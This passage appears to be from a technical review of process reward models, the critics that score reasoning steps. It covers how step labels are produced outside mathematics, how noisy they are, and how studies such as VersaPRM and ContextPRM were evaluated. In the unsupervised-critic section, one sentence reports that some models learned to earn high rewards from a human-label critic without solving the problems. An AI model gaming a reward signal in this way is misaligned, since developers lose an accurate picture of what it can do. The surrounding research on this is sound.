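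In law, a wrong rule can still lead to the right ruling. Suppose an owner must sue within three years of discovering damage, but a reasoning step wrongly counts from the date of the contract. If the owner sued five years after the discovery and nine years after the contract, the claim is too late either way. Nearly every continuation from the wrong step reaches the right ruling, so generating more of them won't expose the error.

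Incomplete tests cause the same problem in code. In the postage program from the section on code, tests with only even weights miss the false claim about rounding. Every continuation that relies on the claim passes, so the hard and soft labels are both 1. Training then penalizes a critic that correctly objects to the claim.

In open-ended science, even matching the answers is difficult. Once a laboratory has found out why a new alloy cracks, a program still has to check whether 80 differently worded explanations agree with the finding. This requires a model as the judge, and its mistakes end up in the labels.

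An agent that has sent an email or changed a live website can't go back and try again. Developers can still use rollouts if they work in a simulator or save the state at every step, but with logs of ordinary use they can judge only the run as a whole. Those judgments are weak evidence about single steps, since Wang and colleagues found errors in more than a third of the successful research runs they studied.

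### Does a missing answer mean a worse critic?

These losses suggest that critics will stay weaker in domains without checkable answers. The argument has four premises:

- Critics need many step labels, and the cheap way to get them starts from a known answer.
- Law, history, open-ended science and much agent work lack such answers, or have answers that a wrong argument can easily reach.
- The substitutes are noisier or scarcer.
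- Noisier labels produce worse critics.

The weakest of these claims is that cheap labels have to come from known answers. A program can label steps in formal logic without known answers, and a model judge doesn't need them either. On the same 860,000 solutions, training on the judge's labels produced a better critic than training on the rollout labels.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a critic with neither step labels nor known answers. Their method asks how plausible a language model finds each possible position of the first error. For position j, they write a plus sign after every step before j and a minus sign after step j, and then add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to these signs:

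score(j) = log p(− after step j) + the sum of log p(+ after step t) over all steps t before j

They place many marked solutions in one sequence, so that the model judges each in light of the earlier ones, and train the critic to choose the error positions with the best joint score. The score could become misleadingly high when every solution had its error marked at the same position, so they also had to correct for this.

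The finished unsupervised critic averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, against 37.2 for the same base model scoring each solution separately. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' rollout-trained critic averaged 40.1, though it has about half as many parameters. When choosing the best of eight answers, the unsupervised critic scored 60.1%, and a critic trained the same way on human labels scored 60.0%.

A small Qwen model rewarded by the critic during training answered about four percentage points more questions correctly than the same model rewarded for correct final answers. The critic trained on human labels was easier to exploit, and some models learned to earn high rewards from it without solving the problems.

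All of these experiments are in mathematics. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their critic may be worse at finding errors than the best supervised critics, and that the method needs a model that can already judge steps sensibly. Because the critic learns from the model's own judgments, training can make those judgments more consistent but can't teach the model facts it lacks.

Some checkable answers also exist outside mathematics. Law and medicine have exams with answer keys, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compares critics trained on a single MMLU-Pro subject with critics trained on all of them. Critics that output only a score did much worse when trained on a single subject, while critics that write an analysis first lost little. For the score-only critics, a shortage of examples may therefore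 matter more than the nature of the subject. Exam questions would supply more examples, but they test settled knowledge and give little guidance on how to check a disputed legal argument or a new scientific claim.

### How noisy the substitutes are

Outside mathematics, the most common substitute is a model judge. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label the steps of their MMLU-Pro traces and did not compare its labels with human ones. VersaPRM's step labels also came from a model.

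In Fan and colleagues' agent benchmark, model-proposed labels matched the annotators' on about seven steps in ten. This is slightly more often than rollout labels do in mathematics, even though the agent labels have three possible values instead of two. The tasks are too different to rank the two methods, and Fan and colleagues used newer models than those that produced the rollout labels. By this measure, though, a model judge on agent runs is no noisier than the method that mathematics critics have relied on for years.

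Written criteria, or rubrics, can reduce the noise much further. GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with human annotators only 2.5% of the time on the specific criteria of Sanayei and colleagues. But someone had to write these criteria for each task. In the legal example, a useful criterion would be "counts the three years from the discovery of the damage", which only a person who knows the law and expects this mistake would think of. With rubrics, experts therefore write criteria instead of labelling steps, which saves effort when many traces answer the same question but not when every question is new.

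Planted errors, such as those in CriticGPT's training data, need no final answer either, though the original work has to be sound.

Filtering also works less well outside mathematics. To train critics that write an analysis, Lee and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B analyse each trace and kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. They did this for critics that judge every step and for critics that judge only the final answer. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, they kept 35,666 analyses for the step critic and 34,286 for the answer critic. Across the MMLU-Pro subjects, where a model had labelled the steps, they kept 94,156 for the step critic and 171,780 for the answer critic.

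The lost analyses were mostly of long traces, so the step critic trained on shorter traces than it later had to judge. The critic tended to improve less over majority voting in subjects where this mismatch was larger (correlation −0.625). Wrong labels may not be the main cause of the smaller gains, though. When the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash correct the step labels, more analyses survived the filter but the critic did no better.

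### What noisy labels do to a critic

Two studies deliberately added label noise. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* replaced some right-answer training traces with flawed ones that kept the label "correct". F1 on ProcessBench tended to fall as the share of replaced traces grew, although the researchers consider their method robust at the levels they tried. Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in a mathematics training set. Step critics that output only a score became much worse at judging whether solutions to grade-school problems were right, while critics that write an analysis were affected far less. The flips were random, but a real judge tends to repeat the same mistake, which a critic could learn as if it were a rule.

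Cleaning up noisy labels can improve a critic a great deal. Xie and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways:

| Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 30.4 |
| After a model judge discards continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step | 44.3 |
| After the critic also revises the labels it strongly disagrees with, over several rounds | 57.4 |

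In the notebook example, the judge would discard the one continuation that rechecked the subtraction, and step 2 would correctly get 0. The middle score is probably a little too low, because the accuracies printed beside it give an average of about 47.

Ding and colleagues obtained an even larger gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, with a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters. They used wrong-answer solutions only for problems that the completer usually solves. Near the suspected error, they replaced the hard label with the soft label divided by the completer's success rate from scratch, capped at 1. Their critic performed about as well as one trained on human labels, so a critic trained on noisy labels isn't necessarily weak.

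These repairs depend on known answers to different degrees. Ding and colleagues' method needs them throughout to measure how often the completer succeeds. Xie and colleagues' last stage uses only the critic's confidence, so it could in principle start from a judge's labels in law or biology. But it assumes that most of the starting labels are right and that the mistakes are scattered, so that a critic trained on them can learn to override the wrong ones.

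A judge that lacks a relevant fact breaks this assumption. If it treats "alpha cells produce insulin" as true, it will accept that claim in every trace that contains it, and the critic will learn to do the same. Even Gemini and DeepSeek missed many knowledge-based errors on LSR-Ben. In mathematics, a known answer can expose some of a judge's mistakes because it doesn't depend on the judge, which is probably why keeping only the cases where the two agree works so well. Without a known answer, removing such errors takes an outside source, such as a reference work or an expert, because a second model judge may have learned the same falsehood from similar training data.

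## Critics trained on subjects other than mathematics

Several teams have trained critics on law, history, biology and other subjects, using step labels generated by a model. Testing whether such a critic locates errors requires reasoning traces that people have labelled step by step, and these are scarce outside mathematics. Most teams have therefore tested their critics indirectly, by measuring whether the critic's scores help to choose the right answer to an exam question.

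### Voting with a critic's scores

In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. Weighted majority voting gives each trace a weight based on the critic's scores, usually the lowest score of any step:

weight of an answer = the sum, over all traces that end in it, of the lowest step score

If the weighted vote gets more questions right than the plain vote, the scores contain useful information. This test needs a known answer to each question but no step labels.

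A better vote does not prove that the critic knows where the errors are. Suppose the question is how many legs six spiders and two ants have altogether. The right answer is 60. Two of five traces reach it, and the other three all go wrong in the same way:

- Step 0. Spiders and ants are insects, so each has six legs.
- Step 1. Eight animals with six legs each have 48 legs.
- Step 2. The answer is 48.

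The plain vote picks 48 by three to two. Two critics, A and B, then score the traces. Both give the two sound traces a lowest score of 0.8, and they score each faulty trace like this:

| Step | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first error) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With either critic, 48 gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 60 gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so both correct the vote equally well. But if a score below 0.5 marks an error, critic A finds the first error in all three faulty traces, while critic B finds it in none. Critic B might be a model that recognizes 48 as the wrong answer without identifying the mistake that led to it.

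The vote can also penalize a critic for correctly finding mistakes. Suppose a trace counts the legs of six spiders and two ants, giving each spider six legs and each ant twelve. It still reaches the correct total, 36 + 24 = 60, so a critic that catches these mistakes lowers the weight of the right answer.

### VersaPRM

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, with 130 to 150 questions per subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, wrote the traces, and each vote used 16 of them.

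They first tested critics trained only on mathematics. The strongest published one in their test, which they call Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, was trained by the ProcessBench team on human labels. (Sun and colleagues tested a later and stronger critic with almost the same name.) The ProcessBench critic raised accuracy on mathematics questions by 4.80 points over the plain vote, from 62.40% to 67.20%, but added only 0.71 points on all the other subjects together. The gains were larger in physics (2.94) and chemistry (2.00), where many steps are calculations, while in philosophy the gain was 0.34 points, or about half a question out of 149.

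To train a critic on more subjects, the team had the same small model write 16 traces for each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, with at most 500 per subject. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then looked for the earliest bad step in each trace. Its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The team used the steps before the bad one as positive examples and the bad one as a negative example, and discarded everything after it. This produced 84,098 labelled traces, of which 47,163 had a bad step.

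VersaPRM is an 8-billion-parameter critic that the team trained first on human labels for mathematics and then on these traces. The table compares it with the same critic before it was trained on the traces. The numbers of training questions come from Lee and colleagues, who reused the data.

| Subject | Plain vote, % | Gain, mathematics training only | Gain, VersaPRM | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
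| Mathematics | 62.40 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 500 |
| All other subjects | 56.61 | 1.10 | 3.68 | 5,250 |
| Law | 35.93 | 0.97 | 7.93 | 500 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 1.80 | 7.46 | 500 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 500 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 1.00 | 4.62 | 417 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 0.47 | 4.30 | 199 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 110 |
| Economics | 62.00 | 0.40 | 2.27 | 500 |
| History | 49.20 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 81 |

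VersaPRM beat the plain vote in every subject. Its largest gain was in law, where it answered 11 or 12 more of the 145 questions correctly. The abstract compares this with a gain of 1.3 points for the Qwen critic, but in the results table 1.3 is Math-Shepherd's gain and the Qwen critic's is 0.35.

The extra training also added 3.5 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 2.6 in the other subjects. Part of the benefit may therefore come from familiarity with MMLU-Pro questions and with the traces of one small model, which supplied both the training and the test material. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one critic on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The critic trained on the mixed sample did better, even on mathematics, so the variety of the data matters as well as its format. Results were similar when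 a model with 70 billion parameters wrote the test traces.

VersaPRM improved voting but was not good at locating errors. On LSR-Ben, its score for finding the first error outside mathematics only matched that of a general model of the same size without thinking.

### Checking the automatic labels

Zeng and colleagues checked their labels by hand on 30 questions. For each question, they judged one trace that the labelling model had called sound and two that it had called faulty, then compared their judgments with the model's. They repeated the check with a simplified prompt. The numbers of traces below were calculated from their percentages.

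| Original label | Agreement, full prompt | Agreement, simplified prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (30 traces) | 83% (25) | 7% (2) |
| Faulty (60 traces) | 70% (42) | 62% (37) |

From the full-prompt results, the team estimates that about 75% of the labels in the whole dataset are right, close to the roughly 80% estimated for PRM800K, the human-labelled mathematics set. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked so few traces. The 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 93% for the 83% figure and about 58% to 80% for the 70% figure. The researchers did the checking themselves and do not mention any specialists in law or medicine. They also do not say whether agreement on a faulty trace meant choosing the same faulty step or only judging the trace to be faulty.

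The fall from 25 sound traces to two is far too large to be chance, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the labelling model needs both the definitions and the correct answer. But the simplified prompt left out both, so it is unclear how much the missing answer contributed. The simplified prompt may also have dropped the full system prompt's instruction to return -1 when every step is acceptable. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether it did, and a model without that instruction might name a bad step in almost every trace.

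This matters for subjects without known answers, where a developer can supply definitions but not the answer. The team did not report a version of the prompt with the definitions and no answer, which would show how good the labels could be in those subjects.

The definitions create another problem for error localization. They count a step as bad if it contradicts the correct answer, so the last step of every wrong-answer trace is bad, and a labelling model that cannot find the real mistake can mark that step instead. Training on such labels would produce something like critic B in the spider example, which improves votes but puts the error too late. The definitions also count a step as bad if it takes a lot of effort to verify, so a correct reference to an obscure court case could become a negative example.

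### Training on coherence

*ContextPRM* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that critics transfer poorly because they learn the facts of particular subjects. It tries to teach a critic to judge whether each step follows sensibly from the one before, which should matter in every subject. It uses the same training traces and starting critic as VersaPRM but changes two things.

One change was that the ContextPRM critic reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, while VersaPRM reads the question and all the steps so far. ContextPRM can therefore detect a sudden jump in the argument but not a contradiction with something three steps earlier.

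The other change was to relabel all 84,098 traces with GPT-4o-mini, using new definitions that put more weight on misread questions, irrelevant steps and conclusions that do not follow. Factual errors still count as bad, so the critic learns to judge more than coherence.

The new labels often differ from the old ones. GPT-4o-mini found an error in 24.7% of the traces originally labelled sound. In those originally labelled faulty, it placed the first error earlier in 57.0% and at the same step in only 40.1%. The researchers regard the new labels as more precise but report no human check. In the spot check by Zeng and colleagues, people had agreed with 70% of the old labels on faulty traces. If that held for the whole set and meant agreement on the exact step, the relabelling replaced a label people would have endorsed in at least 30% of those traces. Some of the changes in labels may only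 reflect the stricter definitions.

In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, weighted voting with ContextPRM beat the plain vote by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. The size of this lead is uncertain, because the ContextPRM paper elsewhere gives VersaPRM's average gain as 2.7 points, and Zeng and colleagues reported 3.3. Even against the 3.3 figure, ContextPRM leads by about three points, or about 40 of roughly 1,300 questions. On mathematics, it scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

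In the same nine subjects, the new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's score and the new way of reading alone added 1.1, while the two together added 4.3. In 43% of the training traces, the new labels placed the first error at an earlier step or marked one where there had been none, yet on their own they hardly changed the vote. Weighted voting therefore seems to be a poor test of whether labels mark the right step.

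One of the paper's examples shows the same thing in a single trace. A man at a football game gets into a fight with a group of three friends. One of them punches him, and an unidentified member of the group hits him with a bottle. The trace reasons that he cannot recover damages for the head injury from the man who punched him, because he cannot prove who swung the bottle. According to the answer key he can, because the three acted together. ContextPRM gave the faulty legal premise a score of 0.98 and dropped below 0.5 only at the next step, the conclusion drawn from it. But its lowest score for the trace was 0.11, so the wrong answer would still lose most of its weight in a vote. VersaPRM gave every step at least 0.89.

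### Judging the answer or judging the steps

An answer-level critic reads the whole trace and gives one score for whether the final answer is right. It cannot identify which step is wrong, but it can be trained using only answers, so it is a useful alternative to a step-level critic when the aim is only to pick the right answer.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared a step-level critic with one trained only on final results, using each to choose the best of 64 answers. The step-level critic had step labels, made by rollouts, only for mathematics, and was trained on final results for everything else. It consistently did better on mathematics, but its results on other subjects depended on model size. With 9 billion parameters, it did better on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, and worse on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. With 32 billion, it did worse on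 LiveCodeBench and better on GPQA. Hou and colleagues concluded that step labels should cover every subject in which developers want to use the critic.

Lee and colleagues could test that advice because VersaPRM's data had step labels in all 14 subjects. They trained step-level and answer-level critics on the same traces. Each kind had two versions, one that outputs only a score and one that writes an analysis before scoring. Each critic then picked the best of several answers from five models.

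On mathematics, with human step labels, the results matched earlier work. Step-level critics did better than answer-level critics when both output only a score, and critics that write an analysis beat both kinds. But across the 14 subjects, the two score-only critics were about equal, the answer-level critic that writes an analysis did best, and the step-level critic that writes one did worst. The ranking held with a different underlying model, and the answer-level critic with an analysis also did best on GPQA's hardest questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat its step-level counterpart on traces from one model and roughly matched it on traces from another.

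Lee and colleagues blame label noise and the length of the traces, since every extra step is another chance to object wrongly. They formalize the effect of length by treating a trace's score as the product of its step probabilities, so that the errors in the logarithms add up. For a trace of T steps, they show that

expected squared error of the log score ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at one step. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones can offset each other by at most ρ per pair. If σ² is 0.04 and the errors are independent, the lower limit is 0.2 for 5 steps and 0.8 for 20.

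For answer-level critics, the team proves that the error stays below a limit that does not depend on T, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the variance of the error has such a limit. Evidence for the contrast with step-level critics therefore has to come from experiments, which partly support it. As traces got longer, step-level critics fell behind answer-level ones at judging whether the final answer was right. The step-level critic that writes an analysis also gained less over the plain vote in subjects with longer traces (correlation −0.608). The correlations for the other three critics lay between −0.06 and 0.40, which is too weak to mean much with 14 subjects.

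The team also found that step-level critics did particularly badly at recognizing correct final answers in ProcessBench traces that contain a mistake, and that larger critics did worse than smaller ones. Answer-level critics did better, and not only by recognizing memorized answers, because their scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other traces.

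These results mean something different for error localization, because a step-level critic that marks such a trace as faulty has done what the first-error task requires. Lee and colleagues give good reasons to prefer answer-level critics for choosing answers in medicine or law, but their comparison outside mathematics did not test whether step-level critics find the errors.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) made a similar comparison using a general model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and other material. The model judged traces either as a whole or step by step. The two methods scored almost the same on competition mathematics, 86.7 for the whole trace and 86.2 step by step. Step-by-step judging scored higher on programming (76.1 against 72.3), but much lower on GPQA (42.6 against 55.9) and on instruction-following tasks (27.5 against 80.5). The researchers also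 found that step-by-step judging can get worse as training makes a model better at producing answers. A model trained to use tools over many turns was much better at step-by-step judging than the other models trained for a single domain.

### Testing localization directly

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes a rare direct test of first-error localization on held-out traces from MMLU-Pro. The researchers' method learns from one label per trace, which says only whether the trace is sound. The critic estimates, for each step t, the probability p_t that an error has occurred by then, and the method combines these into one estimate for the trace:

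estimate = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t / α)

The constant α controls how much the highest probabilities dominate the estimate. With α = 0.2 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.87, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Training pushes the estimate towards the trace's label, so when a trace is faulty, the critic has to find a step that accounts for it.

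When the researchers used only the highest probability instead, the critic learned to give a meaningful score at the last step and trivial scores at all the others. This made it an answer-level critic, much like critic B in the spider example.

Training a critic with step labels raised first-error F1 on the MMLU-Pro traces by only 3.4 points, from 46.01 to 49.45. But the trace labels in this test came from step labels, so they recorded whether the reasoning contained an error, not just whether the final answer was right. In law, a wrong rule can lead to the right ruling, so someone would still have to read the reasoning to produce such labels.

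### Missing knowledge or missing labels

Critics trained on mathematics may do badly in other subjects because they lack the relevant facts, or because they were not trained on examples of good and bad steps in those subjects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes reliable step labels as the central challenge for process reward models (PRMs). Better labelling may solve the problem if labels are the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is missing knowledge, developers need larger or better-informed critics.

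Some of the voting results suggest that training labels matter. VersaPRM's second stage of training raised the gain outside mathematics from 1.10 to 3.68 points without changing the underlying model. Training ContextPRM on a single subject also helped in others. A version trained only on psychology beat the plain vote by 3.6 points on average across subjects, and one trained only on philosophy by 3.4. Psychology traces contain hardly any law or economics, so the critic must have learned something more general about judging arguments in prose.

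Training on physics added only 1.7 points and training on history 1.2. *ContextPRM* attributes the differences between these versions to how much logic each subject involves, but it offers no independent measure of this. History also had by far the fewest training questions, which might explain its small gain. But physics had plenty, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

Other results suggest that how much a critic knows also matters. When Zeng and colleagues used the same multi-subject labels to train a critic built on a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, it did worse than the Llama version, which they attribute to gaps in its general knowledge. A version built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also gained less than one with 8 billion. In most of the law and psychology failures that *ContextPRM* analyses, the critic did not know a legal doctrine or the levels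 of a clinical scale. VersaPRM also missed many knowledge-based errors on LSR-Ben.

Extra labels have also helped little so far. Zeng and colleagues used a model to insert 73,829 more errors into correct steps, but training on them did not significantly improve the critic. The corrected labels that Lee and colleagues tried did not improve their critic either.

The two explanations probably apply at different stages. A critic trained only on mathematics seems to lack practice with other kinds of argument, and training on a modest number of imperfect labels provides much of that practice. Knowledge-based errors remain after that, and labels help with them only if the critic or its labeller knows the relevant fact. The labelling test supports this account only weakly, because the simplified prompt removed the definitions as well as the answer.

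*PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that look up documents while they answer. This critic judges both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. This avoids part of the problem because the critic can read the relevant rule instead of having to remember it, but it still depends on the search finding the right passage.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of missing subject knowledge from the effect of missing step labels. Researchers could take two base models that differ in what they know about a subject, train each with and without step labels from that subject, and score all four resulting models on human-labelled traces by type of error. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, the model that knows more should find more false facts with or without the labels. If missing labels are the obstacle, training on them should close most of the gap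 between the two models.
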